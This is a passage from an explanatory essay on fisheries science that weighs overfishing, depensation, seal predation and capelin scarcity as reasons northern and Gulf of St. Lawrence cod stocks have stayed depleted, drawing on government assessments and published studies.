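Missing catch could matter more for 1998 to 2002 and still leave natural mortality as the larger cause of death. Regular and colleagues estimate a fishing mortality (F) of 0.21 and a natural mortality (M) of 1.04 for six-year-old fish in 2001. If the true catch was double the model's estimate, F would be 0.43 and M would be 0.83, still about twice as high.

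The argument is strongest for the early 1990s. Average M in the model peaks at 2.5, a rate that would kill 92% of the fish in a year, and Regular and colleagues accept that unreported catch may explain part of that peak. Lilly and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shelton and Lilly, who worked out how much the standard assumptions had to change for catches and surveys to agree. They judged that unreported deaths from the offshore fishery were the most plausible main cause of the mismatch, and that higher natural mortality and changes in the survey also contributed.

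The same problem arises for a cod stock off southwestern Nova Scotia, for which Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2019/015* (2019) estimated a natural mortality (M) of 1.57 without reliable figures for unreported catch and discards. A high M therefore represents deaths that the model could not assign to fishing, though fishing may have caused some of them.

### How many years the fishing cost

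By a rough calculation, the 1998–2002 fishery could explain about four years of the delay. For cod that were six years old in 1998, the estimates of F over the next five years add up to about 1.05. For every 100 of those fish that would otherwise have been alive at the end of 2002, fishing left 35. If the same held for all spawners, the stock would have been almost three times as large without the fishery. This overstates the loss, because boats had been catching the younger spawners for less time. At the 27% yearly growth that followed, the stock would need a little over four years to make up that difference, and perhaps somewhat longer to make up for the offspring the caught fish would have produced.

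Four years is a serious loss, and the food fishery of 1993 probably added to it. Continued fishing therefore explains a good part of the delay in the 1990s and early 2000s. But even the growth after 2003 does not clearly prove that closing the fishery worked, because natural mortality fell at the same time. For five-year-olds, estimated natural mortality dropped from 0.94 in 2003 to 0.42 in 2004, a much larger change than the fall in fishing mortality.

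Fishing does not explain why so many cod were dying of other causes, or why growth stopped in 2016 under light fishing. It also cannot explain why cod in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence kept declining when the catch was negligible.

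## The view that a depleted population holds itself down

Depensation is one explanation for the continued decline in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence. Overfishing may have left the stock too small to grow.

Weak depensation lowers growth per fish but leaves it above zero, so a stock closed to fishing still recovers, though later than the logistic model predicts. Critical depensation makes growth negative below a threshold. Hilborn and colleagues note that alternative stable states generally require critical depensation. Much of the dispute about cod comes from people using "Allee effect" for both cases.

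### How small numbers can slow growth

The simplest mechanism is failure to find a mate. Suppose that a female has the same small chance, p, of meeting each of the N males in a stock. The chance that she meets none of them is about e^(−pN), which gives

share of females that mate = 1 − e^(−pN)

When males are plentiful, nearly every female mates, even if some of the males are lost. The share of females that mate falls steeply only when males are very scarce. If half the females mate when the stock is at 4% of its largest recorded size, then 97% mate at 20%, 82% at 10%, and 16% at 1%. Cod gather in dense schools to spawn, so they can probably find mates at lower numbers than the assumption of random search implies.

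Predators can do the same thing to adult fish. A seal can eat only so much in a year, and when cod are abundant, seals eat their fill. They keep eating nearly the same number as the stock declines, so each remaining cod is more likely to be eaten. Ecologists call this pattern a type II functional response. In a type III response, predators switch to other prey once cod become scarce, which eases the pressure on the cod. The stock may then settle in a "predator pit", where it neither recovers nor dies out.

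A third mechanism is that the fish cod eat may keep the cod population low. Adult cod feed on herring and other small fish, some of which eat cod eggs and larvae or compete with young cod for food. When boats remove the adult cod, the small fish may multiply, and fewer young cod then survive to replace the adults. Carl Walters and James Kitchell set out this idea in 2001, and Hilborn and colleagues cite their food-web models as showing how a stock could stay depleted.

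Some evidence supports part of this view. Neuenhoff, Swain and colleagues, in *Continued decline of a collapsed population of Atlantic cod (Gadus morhua)*, attribute the good survival of young cod in the southern Gulf in the 1970s mainly to a collapse of the small fish that ate their eggs and larvae. But after the cod collapsed, the combined density of herring and capelin rose only from 10.2 to 13.0 tonnes per square kilometre, and young cod did not start dying faster. The mechanism is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't seem to be what kept that stock depleted.

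### A worked example with predators

Suppose that a fixed number of seals hunts a cod stock. Let B be the biomass of the stock in thousands of tonnes, and let the seals kill cod at a yearly rate of

M = 0.9 / (1 + B/50)

Without the seals, the stock would grow at a rate of 0.4 a year. Net growth is 0.4 − M, which is zero when 1 + B/50 equals 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. This happens at B = 62.5, so the threshold is 62,500 tonnes. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out the carrying capacity that would eventually stop a real stock from growing.

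| Size of the stock, tonnes | M from seals | Cod eaten a year at that rate, tonnes | Net growth rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.18 | 36,000 | +0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 30,000 | +0.10 |
| 62,500 | 0.40 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.45 | 22,500 | −0.05 |
| 25,000 | 0.60 | 15,000 | −0.20 |

The stock recovers if managers close the fishery at 100,000 tonnes, but not if they wait until it has fallen to 50,000. The seals eat less cod in total from the smaller stock, but they take a larger share of it.

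The failure would be hard to notice at first. A stock closed to fishing at 50,000 tonnes takes about six years to halve, then less than three years to halve again. In the early years the stock would barely change, and if the surveys were noisy, managers might mistake its decline for slow growth.

If the number of seals doubles, the 0.9 in the formula becomes 1.8 and the threshold rises to 175,000 tonnes. A stock of 100,000 tonnes that was recovering would then shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, even with no fishing. Neuenhoff and colleagues call this an emergent Allee effect, in which a depleted stock cannot withstand a change that a large stock could have survived. They use the term demographic Allee effect for cases where small numbers alone are enough to reduce growth.

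Delay also makes a rescue harder. In this example, managers would have to remove about 11% of the seals to turn around a stock of 50,000 tonnes, a third at 25,000 tonnes, and 56% when the stock is close to zero.

### Tests on many stocks

Scientists usually look for depensation by comparing recruitment with the spawning stock that produced it. As a stock shrinks, each tonne of spawners yields more recruits under compensation and fewer under depensation.

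For a long time these tests found almost no evidence of depensation. Hilborn and colleagues describe three of them. In 1995 Ransom Myers and three co-authors found no more stocks with significant depensation than chance would produce. In 1997 Liermann and Hilborn reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates the strength of the effect, and the most likely values were at or near zero. In 2012 Keith and Hutchings used newer data and found strong evidence in only one of 104 species and weak evidence in another three.

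Hilborn and colleagues then ran their own test on 113 stocks that had fallen below 20% of their largest recorded biomass. Adding depensation to the recruitment model improved the fit for four stocks, including North Sea herring and southern Grand Bank cod. When they repeated the test with surplus production, which also reflects deaths among adults, the fit improved for eight of 109 stocks. Two of the recruitment datasets and four of the surplus production datasets passed a conventional significance test. Chance alone would produce five or six of each. They advised that managers need not worry much about a depensation threshold, since there are plenty of other reasons to keep stocks from falling so low.

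Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, came to a very different conclusion about the cod off Newfoundland's south coast, a stock that managers call 3Ps after its fishing area. One of the curves they fitted was

R = R∞ / (1 + (S50/S)^c)

Here R is recruitment, S is the spawning stock biomass (SSB), R∞ is the highest recruitment possible, and S50 is the SSB that produces half of it. The curve shows ordinary compensation when c is 1, but when c is above 1, recruitment falls faster than the spawning stock when the stock is small. If c is 2, for example, halving a very small spawning stock cuts recruitment to about a quarter.

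Using data from 1959 to 2017, Perälä and colleagues estimated a 100% probability that c is above 1. They put the threshold at 86,200 tonnes with this curve and 90,400 tonnes with another, or 44% and 46% of the largest SSB on record. With narrower limits on the other parameters, the estimates fell to 61,600 and 65,400 tonnes. Even these, about a third of the largest SSB, are hard to reconcile with the pooled analysis by Hilborn and colleagues. For the two groups with plenty of data, bottom-dwelling fish and open-water fish, they found almost no support for an effect that halves reproduction at more than 4% of a stock's largest size. Two of their fits to single stocks put the size at which reproduction halves higher, at 30% and 97%, but very low values fitted those data almost as well.

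However, a stock below the threshold that Perälä and colleagues calculated may still grow. The threshold is the point where the curve of recruitment against spawners changes from bending upward to bending downward, and below it the stock reproduces less well per fish. The south-coast stock has grown from well below that level. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), its SSB was about 35,000 tonnes in 1993 and increased during the moratorium that followed.

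Winter, Vasilyeva and Vladimirov (2023), in *Spawner weight and ocean temperature drive Allee effect dynamics in Atlantic cod*, went further and reported Allee effects in most of the 17 cod stocks they studied, which did not include the one off the south coast. They separated the effect of the number of spawners from the effects of the spawners' weight and the sea temperature. In 13 stocks, recruitment per spawner fell at low spawner numbers even without the effects of weight or temperature.

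Winter and colleagues set a low bar, which helps explain why that figure seems so hard to reconcile with one species in 104. They excluded declines of 6% or less but counted Icelandic cod, which had a drop of 11% from the peak. The thresholds ranged from 8% to 100% of the largest SSB in the data, and they accept that the highest ones fit poorly with the usual idea of an Allee effect as something that happens at low numbers. They also found no relation between the strength of the effect and the time that stocks took to recover. Northeast Arctic cod show a clear effect by this measure, yet spent only three years below a fifth of their largest SSB while fishing was lighter than average.

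For northern cod, Winter and colleagues put the threshold at 75% or more of the largest spawning stock biomass in their data. This cannot be a hard threshold, because the stock grew quickly from far lower levels after 1995 and again after 2005. If critical depensation exists in this stock, it must begin below those levels or depend on conditions that did not hold in those years.

### Too few observations, and an environment that can mimic the effect

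All these tests are limited because scientists have hardly any data at the population sizes where depensation matters most. Of the 128 datasets behind the two tests of the 1990s, only 26 had high statistical power. Hilborn and colleagues had many more depleted stocks, but few had fallen to around 1% of their unfished size, and the researchers could not rule out depensation at that level.

The mating example shows why the loss is hard to detect. If half the females mate when a stock is at 4% of its largest size, the loss is 3% at a fifth of the largest size and 18% at a tenth. Recruitment can double or halve from one year to the next for other reasons, so nobody could detect an 18% loss in a handful of data points. The loss reaches 84% at 1% of the largest size, but very few stocks have been measured at that size. Some stocks that fell that low may be missing from the data because scientists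 tend to stop assessing a stock after it is fished to commercial extinction.

Perälä and colleagues showed that the evidence for depensation depends heavily on a few years with few spawners. They fed their models one year of data at a time, starting in 1959. With only the early years, they could barely distinguish compensation from depensation. The probability of depensation passed 90% only after 1976, once the data included such years, and it soon reached 100%.

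This is a good argument for collecting data at low abundance, but it also means that the models' results became certain because of about 20 years of data from essentially one decline. If conditions for young cod happened to worsen over the same years, the data would look much the same.

Suppose that each tonne of spawners produces 1,000 recruits when water conditions are good and 500 when they are bad, whatever the size of the stock. The stock is large at first, but then conditions turn bad and it shrinks over the next few years. A graph would show 1,000 recruits per tonne when the stock was large and 500 when it was small, which looks exactly like depensation even though the population has none.

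To tell an Allee effect from the effect of bad conditions, scientists need to see a large stock in bad conditions or a small stock in good ones. Winter and colleagues concede that without data on bad conditions at high abundance, an Allee effect is hard to separate from bad conditions that happened to coincide with low abundance. Their model includes temperature, which helps, but it cannot include every condition that matters to young fish.

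Recruitment tests also miss any depensation that acts through adult deaths. Stock size seems to matter more when scientists measure a stock's total production. In the analysis of environmental regimes that Hilborn and colleagues cite, stock size best explained changes in surplus production for 24% of stocks, and a mixture of stock size and regimes best explained them for another 45%. But in the mixed cases, regimes accounted for about 80% of the variation.

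### Cod and grey seals in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence

The southern Gulf is the clearest case of a depleted cod stock failing to replace itself, and the deaths there are among adults. The figures below come from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, NAFO Division 4T-4Vn (November-April), Atlantic Cod* (2024).

| Year | SSB, tonnes | Commercial cod fishery |
|---|---|---|
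| 1981 | 370,000 | Open |
| 1993 | 102,000 | Closed in September |
| 1997 | 120,000 | Still closed |
| 2009 | 36,000 | Closed again |
| 2016 | 27,000 | Closed |
| 2023 | 12,000 | Closed |

The first closure seemed to help slightly. The government then allowed a small fishery in 1998 and reopened the commercial fishery in 1999 with a quota of 6,000 tonnes. It closed the fishery for 2003, reopened it from 2004 with quotas of 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes, and closed it again in 2009. The stock shrank throughout. Fishing probably contributed, but from 2004 to 2008 the yearly catch never exceeded 3,010 tonnes, which is only about 8% of the spawning stock in 2009, after it had shrunk further.

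Since 2009, boats have landed between 31 and 172 tonnes of cod a year, almost all of it as bycatch or for science, food and recreation. The stock still lost two-thirds of its remaining spawners by 2023. Natural mortality (M) among cod aged five and over has risen from about 0.2 to above 0.8, which means that more than 55% of them die in a year.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates a 97% probability that, if recent conditions continue, the spawning stock biomass will fall below 1,000 tonnes within 50 years, even with no fishing. It treats that level as commercial extinction. The stock had zero probability of rising above its limit reference point by 2028 even when that point was 80,000 tonnes, and the department has since raised it to 210,000 tonnes.

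Poor adult survival is a bigger problem for the cod than a lack of young fish. Several fairly good groups of young cod appeared between 2016 and 2020, though recruitment has been low since.

The department considers grey seals the most likely cause. As grey seals in Atlantic Canada recovered from earlier hunting, their number grew from about 8,000 in 1960 to 500,000 in 2014. Many of them feed away from the southern Gulf cod, so Neuenhoff and colleagues used satellite tracking to estimate how much time seals spend among the cod. Their estimate rose from 9,800 seal-years in 1971 to 60,600 in 2010, where one seal-year is one seal feeding there for a year.

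Neuenhoff and colleagues then built a type II functional response into a model of the cod stock. As the number of adult cod fell from 440 million to 49 million, the share of them that each seal took rose 3.4-fold. The estimated natural mortality rate (M) from seals averaged 0.08 until the mid-1980s and reached 0.66 in 2010. In the model, seals contributed little to the original collapse but were the main cause of adult deaths from the late 1990s on.

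The totals are at least plausible. A grey seal eats up to about two tonnes of food a year. If adult cod made up 20% of the diet, as Neuenhoff and colleagues assumed for 2010, seals would have eaten about 24,000 tonnes of adult cod over 60,600 seal-years. That is roughly half of the model's adult cod stock that year, which was about 49,000 tonnes.

The 20% is the least certain number in this calculation. Adult cod made up 8% of the diet in samples from seals near the shore, taken mostly in summer, and 41% in samples from seals hunting around a huge winter gathering of cod off Cape Breton. Nobody had sampled most of the other places and seasons. The model fitted the data well with a share of 15% or more and poorly with 10% or less. Stomach contents may also understate the share, because researchers identify cod by their ear bones, and fishers often report large cod with only the belly bitten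 out by a seal.

The close match between seals and cod deaths after 2003 also calls for caution, because it is partly built into the model. Neuenhoff and colleagues assumed that by 2003 deaths from all other causes had returned to the level of the early 1970s, so the model could attribute any extra adult deaths after that only to seals. They defend the assumption fairly well. Cod were in better physical condition by then, and even if half the catch had gone unreported in 2008, the unreported fish would have explained only 5% of the estimated M.

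Studies elsewhere have disagreed. In early models for the eastern Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, grey seals ate mostly small cod and so could not explain the deaths of adults. O'Boyle and Sinclair later argued that the diet samples behind those models came from places with unusually many young cod, and attributed much of the rise in adult mortality to seals. Work on cod west of Scotland also found that the risk from seals increased as the stock declined. The corresponding argument for northern cod concerns harp seals and a shortage of capelin.

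The southern Gulf stock's history is some of the best evidence that its threshold moved. The SSB was about 120,000 tonnes in the mid-1970s and tripled by 1981 while the fishery stayed open. In 1997 it was again about 120,000 tonnes, but this time it declined. If the threshold depended only on the number of cod, the stock would have recovered both times or neither time. By the 1990s there were far more seals, and the small fish that eat cod eggs were no longer scarce. Neuenhoff and colleagues attribute much of the rise in M to the growing number of seals, which makes it largely an emergent Allee effect.

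The cod are in danger because there are many seals and few cod, so the earlier overfishing still matters. Cod and grey seals were both abundant before the mid-1800s. Neuenhoff and colleagues estimate that the southern Gulf may have held about 735,000 tonnes of cod then, and that today's seals would add less than 0.2 to the mortality of a stock that large.

What would it take to reverse this? Neuenhoff and colleagues projected the stock forward with no fishing and different numbers of seals:

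| Change in seal numbers from 2014 | Chance that the SSB falls below 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|
| None | 99% by 2051 |
| 25% fewer | 99% by 2082 |
| 50% fewer | 88% after 100 years |
| 65% fewer | 16% after 100 years |

Even with 65% fewer seals, the stock had only a 23% chance of being above the old LRP after a century. A cull might also reduce the number of cod larvae that survive, because seals eat herring and herring eat young cod. On the other hand, the seals may switch to other prey as cod become rarer, which would keep the cod in a predator pit instead of letting them disappear, though Neuenhoff and colleagues saw no sign of this in their data.

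### South-coast cod in November 2026

The cod off Newfoundland's south coast are also in serious trouble. The fisheries department saw no signs of recovery and would review its rebuilding plan, Fagan (2026) reported on 6 November in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*. The department's assessment relied on preliminary figures because it did not have its main data on spawning biomass for 2026. Officials blamed record ocean temperatures, according to Ardis (2026), in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*, and a department scientist recommended severe limits on the catch. The fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, agreed that the stock could not take more pressure and did not expect to change the current plan (VOCM's *Minister says it’s Unlikely South Coast Cod TAC Will Go Against* (2026)).

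A year earlier, the outlook was slightly better. Fisheries and Oceans Canada had projected that spawning stock biomass would rise from 19,300 tonnes in 2024 to 26,700 in 2026, but that was only 40% of the limit reference point. It also warned that the model kept overestimating the stock.

Heavy fishing probably caused the decline that began in the late 1990s. The moratorium ended in 1997, and by 1999 fishing mortality (F) had risen from under 0.02 to 0.3. Fishing does not explain the stock's present state, because F has been between 0.02 and 0.04 since 2020. Adults are also dying of natural causes at a much lower rate than in the southern Gulf. Natural mortality (M) was 0.31 in 2025, close to its long-term average. The visible problems are that few young fish join the stock and that the fish are small. Cod aged six and over weigh on average 57% less than cod of the same ages did in the mid-1980s.

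Perälä and colleagues would predict low recruitment for a stock this small, but their explanation fits the changes in recruitment less well. The SSB has been at roughly 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes since 2009, while yearly recruitment fell to between 10 and 12 million fish in 2015–2017 and then recovered to about 30 million from 2022. Stock size barely changed, so something else must have caused most of that threefold difference.

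Recent spawners are not obviously unproductive either. Thirty million recruits from about 20,000 tonnes of spawners is 1,500 per tonne. At that rate, 49,000 tonnes of spawners would produce the long-term average of 73 million recruits, and the stock was larger than that for most of the period before 2000. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the department has been revising recruitment downward. Since Perälä and colleagues did their analysis, it has also lowered its SSB estimates for years as far back as the early 1990s, which makes recruitment per spawner in the later years look higher than it did in their data.

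The stock has also been small under two sets of conditions, a comparison that most tests lack. In the mid-1990s, with almost no fishing and cooler water, it grew from about 35,000 tonnes. In the 2020s, with very little fishing and much warmer water, it has hardly grown from about 20,000 tonnes. This suggests that the warmer water is limiting growth more than the stock's small size is. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the stock is smaller now than it was in the 1990s, and some of the growth then may have come from young fish that were already alive when the fishery closed.

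## The view that the environment changed and cod lacked food

Around 1990, the sea off Newfoundland and Labrador may have stopped producing enough food for a large cod stock. On this view, northern cod stayed scarce for decades because the food shortage lasted, and a complete ban on fishing would not have brought them back much sooner.

### From sea ice to cod

Cod off Newfoundland depend heavily on capelin, a small fish that eats zooplankton, tiny animals that drift in the sea. Zooplankton eat microscopic plants that bloom in spring as the sea ice retreats. Mariano Koen-Alonso, a scientist at the fisheries department, told National Observer that the timing of the retreat and the bloom mostly determines how many capelin there are. Early blooms favour one particularly important kind of zooplankton, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Divisions 2J+3KL Capelin to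 2025* (2026).

The department's capelin forecast gives a rough idea of how much the timing of the ice retreat matters. For 2026 it predicted 367,000 tonnes of capelin if the ice started to retreat on 11 March and 241,000 tonnes if it started on 1 April. The ranges around those figures overlap widely, and the forecast for a retreat starting on 4 March was slightly lower than the one for 11 March.

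Capelin collapsed in 1991, during a cold phase, and have never regained their earlier numbers. The department estimates their biomass each spring with a sound-based survey of part of the stock's range. The median estimate was 3,697,000 tonnes for 1982–1990 and 190,000 tonnes for 1991–2024, a drop of 95%. Even in the best years since the collapse, biomass has reached only about a fifth of the earlier level.

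Fishing probably did not cause the capelin collapse. Boats landed about 46,000 tonnes of capelin a year in the 1980s, or about 1% of the surveyed biomass. But the department cautions that the effects of this fishery are poorly understood, because it targets fish about to spawn. Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, wrote in The Conversation (2025) that nobody knows why capelin have not recovered.

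A shortage of capelin could make cod grow more slowly, produce fewer young or starve. There is some evidence that cod starved. During the collapse, they became thinner and smaller for their age, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. Government scientists later used cod's body condition to estimate how many were starving, and their estimates roughly followed those of natural mortality (M).

A lack of young fish is a less likely explanation for recent years. Since 2015 the number of cod recruits has averaged about 80% of its level before the collapse, yet the spawning stock made no lasting gain from 2016 to 2024. Cod aged three and over have also become smaller for their age since 2015, as one would expect if many young fish were competing for too little food.

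The department's limit reference point (LRP) for capelin, 155,000 tonnes, is perhaps the simplest summary of this view. It is the amount of capelin that would keep northern cod at their own LRP if nobody fished for cod. The median capelin biomass since the collapse is only 1.2 times that limit, and the spawning stock biomass (SSB) of cod was also 1.2 times its limit in 2022 and 2023. The match may be partly coincidence, and the department derived the capelin limit from the relation between the two species. But if the calculation is roughly right, cod could not have risen far above the Critical Zone in a typical year since 1991, even without fishing.

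### How the assessment model includes capelin

The model behind the cod assessment allows natural mortality to rise when there is less capelin for each cod. Regular, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, give the equation, which in simplified form is

M = m × (capelin/cod)^β × e^δ

Here m is a baseline rate of natural mortality, and capelin/cod is the ratio of the two survey indices. The exponent β measures how strongly cod deaths respond to that ratio, and δ is any change in M that the other terms don't explain. The estimate of β is negative, so M rises when capelin become scarcer. If β were −0.25, for example, halving the capelin available per cod would raise M by 19%, and a 95% drop would more than double it.

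According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, periods of high natural mortality in cod coincide with declines in capelin relative to cod, and the effect of capelin accounts for most of the estimated natural mortality since 2010.

The ratio also means that hunger should ease when there are few cod left to share the capelin. A rough calculation suggests that this matters a great deal:

| Period | Capelin, tonnes | Cod, tonnes | Capelin per tonne of cod |
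|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | 3,697,000 | About 900,000 (aged four and over) | 4.1 |
| 1998 | 190,000 | 28,000 (spawners) | 6.8 |
| 2022 | 190,000 | 284,000 (spawners) | 0.7 |

The table uses median capelin figures for each era and two different measures of cod, so only large differences are meaningful. The few cod alive in 1998 may have had about as much capelin each as cod had in the 1980s, whereas those in 2022 had far less. A shortage of capelin therefore fits the stall of 2016–2024 much better than the low numbers of the late 1990s. Similarly, Regular and colleagues found that the capelin effect helped explain the change in M during the collapse, a peak around 2010 and a later increase, but they did not list the high mortality of the early 2000s among the changes it explained.

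### Capelin and harp seals compared

Many people in Newfoundland blame harp seals for the missing cod. These seals spend the summer in the Arctic, move south in autumn and give birth on pack ice, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northwest Atlantic Harp Seals in 2024*. Their numbers grew strongly from the early 1970s, peaked at about 7.5 million in 1998 and fell to 4.4 million by 2024.

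Regular and colleagues tested about 20 versions of the cod model, with capelin, harp seals, both or neither. A shortage of capelin raised the mortality of cod from about age three or four. Seals mainly raised the mortality of cod up to age three, with a weaker effect on those aged four to eight. This fits the evidence from seal stomachs, in which scientists found more than 5,000 cod ear bones, none from a fish older than seven.

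Earlier studies could easily have missed this effect because it is on young fish. A 2014 study by Buren, Koen-Alonso and Stenson found that fishing and capelin drove changes in the cod stock and that harp seals did not. But it modelled the total weight of the stock, and cod aged two and under make up less than 10% of that weight, so seals could eat a great many of them before the total changed noticeably.

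The table compares four versions of the model that allow a different baseline M before, during and after the collapse. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower scores are better. The last two columns give the baseline M as a multiple of its 1954–1990 value, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Included in the model | AIC, points above the best version | Baseline M, 1991–1994 | Baseline M, 1995–2020 |
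|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.2 | 7.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Capelin | 14.9 | 6.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Harp seals | 5.9 | 6.1 times | 2.2 times |
| Both | 0 | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |

Adding seals improved the fit more than adding capelin did. This also held in the versions with a single baseline for all years, where seals improved the score by 19 points and capelin by 8. The result appears to conflict with the department's position that capelin drive the stock, although the department is mainly concerned with adult cod.

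The table also shows that capelin and seals leave much unexplained. Even with both in the model, baseline M was 4.5 times as high during the collapse as before it, and it has been more than twice as high since. But the model may somewhat understate the effect of capelin. They were scarce throughout the later periods, so a separate baseline for those years can include deaths caused by hunger.

### The dispute over harp seals

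The argument intensified again in October 2025, when Eddy and colleagues at Memorial University published a study in *Marine Ecology Progress Series*. They combined the stomach contents of 7,710 harp seals with chemical analyses of seal muscle, which show what an animal has eaten over a longer period. They then used these diets in a food-web model to compare the seals with the fishery. From 2018 to 2020, harp seals ate 24 times as much cod, Greenland halibut and American plaice as boats caught, and caused 17 times as many deaths among the species that both take. Eddy argued in The Conversation that cod assessments should include seals.

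The fishing union FFAW-Unifor welcomed the research in *New Seal Study Confirms What Harvesters Have Known for Years* (2025), which said that seals were having "a major impact on groundfish recovery". The fisheries department accepted that seals affect fish populations but replied that capelin biomass drives the size of the northern cod stock, according to CTV News' *New research on seal eating habits reignites passionate debate in N.L. fishery*.

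The figure of 24 depends as much on the size of the catch as on how much the seals eat. Eddy told VOCM that seals ate just over 1.5 times the catch in the mid-1980s, so the ratio has increased about 16-fold. Over the same period, landings of northern cod fell about 25-fold. The ratio would have risen steeply even if seals had kept eating the same amount, and Eddy said that they now eat less than in the 1980s. The figure also combines three species, so it does not measure how much of the total was cod.

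Even if seals kill many cod, removing seals might not bring the cod back. Eddy and Pablo Vajas tested this in a second study, using a standard food-web program that tracks how much each group of animals eats and simulates what happens when one group grows or shrinks. Vajas and Eddy's *Exploring Ecosystem Impacts in Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) describes the design. They modelled three periods (1985–1987, 2013–2015 and 2018–2020) and, for the last one, treated the Newfoundland and Labrador shelf and the Grand Banks separately. They assumed that half the seals' biomass was in each region, then repeated the analysis with 80% on the shelf.

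The Wildlife Society's *Are harp seals hampering cod recovery* reports the main results:

| Change in the simulation | Cod on the Newfoundland and Labrador shelf | Cod on the Grand Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% fewer harp seals | About 3% more | About 8% more |
| About 50% more capelin, same number of seals | Full recovery, defined as above 85% of historical abundance | Rise from under 25% of historical abundance to between 25% and 85% |

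These results agree with an earlier government briefing reported by VOCM, where scientists said a seal cull would have no measurable effect on cod recovery. They also pointed out that cod and similar fish had improved from very low levels while harp seals were still increasing.

The capelin result seems too optimistic. In 2013 and 2014 the capelin index was around four times its median since the collapse. Cod grew well in those years but remained far from a full recovery, though a two-year peak is a weak test of what a lasting increase would do.

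Food-web models also depend on an assumption about whether predators or food supply control the system. *Fishing on ecosystems*, an earlier simulation of the same waters, reproduced the collapse and the long delay in recovery only by assuming that predators and fishing were in control. It concluded that overfishing caused the collapse and that harp seals slowed the recovery. A modeller who assumes that food supply is in control is likely to find that capelin matter most, so these simulations can't settle the dispute by themselves.

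On balance, harp seals probably kill enough young cod to slow the stock's growth, particularly when cod are scarce, but the case for a cull is weak. To estimate the seals' effect, Regular and colleagues assumed that seals keep hunting cod as cod become rare. Seals may switch to other prey, although several of those species also collapsed in the early 1990s. The model's estimates of seal predation are also uncertain. In the versions that used diet data directly, Regular and colleagues assumed that cod made up 3.2% of the seals' diet every year but let the model depart widely from that figure. The estimated consumption then partly followed an index of ocean climate, so it may include deaths that bad conditions caused.

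### Evidence for productivity regimes

Other fish declined along with cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that the whole ecosystem collapsed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which it associates with extreme cold and overfishing. Shellfish increased afterwards but did not make up for the lost fish, and total biomass is still below its earlier level. This is what one would expect if the ecosystem had become less productive. The decline of capelin is the most persuasive evidence because fleets caught so few capelin but heavily fished many of the other species.

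Similar shifts seem to be common elsewhere, judging by the analysis of regimes that Hilborn and colleagues cite. However, that kind of analysis identifies a regime from a lasting change in a stock's average production, which could have many causes. Southern Gulf cod, for example, would show a clear drop in productivity, but grey seals probably caused much of it. Fishing could also produce an apparent regime by leaving a stock with smaller, younger spawners. To show that the environment was responsible, scientists need separate evidence, such as temperatures or food supplies, and ideally several shifts in each direction. Northern cod have had one large downward shift since reliable records began, and many other things changed in the same years, so almost any of them would correlate with it.

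A regime is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Three or four poor years could be ordinary bad luck, and managers who wait for proof may keep setting catches as if the stock were still productive.

### The deaths of 1992 to 1994

The best evidence that something other than recorded fishing killed cod comes from the years around the closure. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that M among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to about 2.5 around 1992–1994. If M stayed at 2.5 for two years, fewer than 1% of the fish would survive. M has averaged 0.47 since 1995.

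Acoustic surveys of the Bonavista corridor make such a rapid loss believable. Cod there declined by 98% between June 1992 and June 1994, an instantaneous rate of loss of about 2.0 a year, although the offshore fishery had already closed and the reported catch was small. Either most of those cod died of other causes, boats landed enormous unreported catches, or the fish moved somewhere the surveys missed.

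It is harder to show that hunger was the cause. The timing fits, since capelin collapsed in 1991 and cod lost condition. But the department has no capelin survey for 1993, 1994 or 1995. The model fills such gaps by treating the capelin index as drifting randomly from year to year, so its capelin estimates for the years when the most cod died rest on almost no direct data. Mortality dropped in 1995, although capelin remained scarce. Perhaps so few cod were left that the survivors had enough to eat. The extreme cold may also have killed cod directly or weakened them, which would help explain why capelin and seals together account for so little of the spike in mortality.

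Some of the spike in estimated natural mortality (M) may reflect unrecorded catch or fish that moved out of the survey area, because an estimate of M that varies over time can include both. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the causes of the large changes in M are not fully understood.

### What fishing had already done

A lack of food cannot explain why the cod stock shrank from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, because fishing mortality (F) was higher than natural mortality (M) for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. The environmental view is much stronger for the years after 1990, when M was higher than F every year.

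Fishing may also have made the cod less able to survive bad conditions. Hutchings objected that the cold before the collapse had precedents. In the fishery's history of about 500 years, the water had been as cold or colder before the mid-twentieth century without a comparable collapse. Hutchings argued that a population's size, age structure and natural mortality affect how it responds to such stress, and that it is unhelpful to treat overfishing and the environment as alternative explanations.

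Age structure shows how this could work. With natural mortality (M) at 0.2 and no fishing, 37% of five-year-old cod live to the age of ten. Adding fishing mortality (F) of 0.5 reduces that to 3%. The unfished stock can lose several years of young fish to cold water and still have plenty of adults left to spawn when conditions improve. The fished stock has to replace nearly all its spawners within five years, so the same cold spell could leave it with almost none.

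## What the recent rise of northern cod shows

At the start of 2026, the spawning stock of northern cod was more than fifty times as large as in 1995. People still disagree about whether it has recovered, largely because the government replaced the stock's limit reference point (LRP) in 2023. They also disagree about why it grew.

### The old limit and the new one

From 2010, the LRP for northern cod was the average spawning stock biomass (SSB) of the 1980s, the last period in which the stock produced medium numbers of young fish. The 2021 assessment put the stock at 411,000 tonnes, or 52% of that limit, which implies a limit of about 790,000 tonnes.

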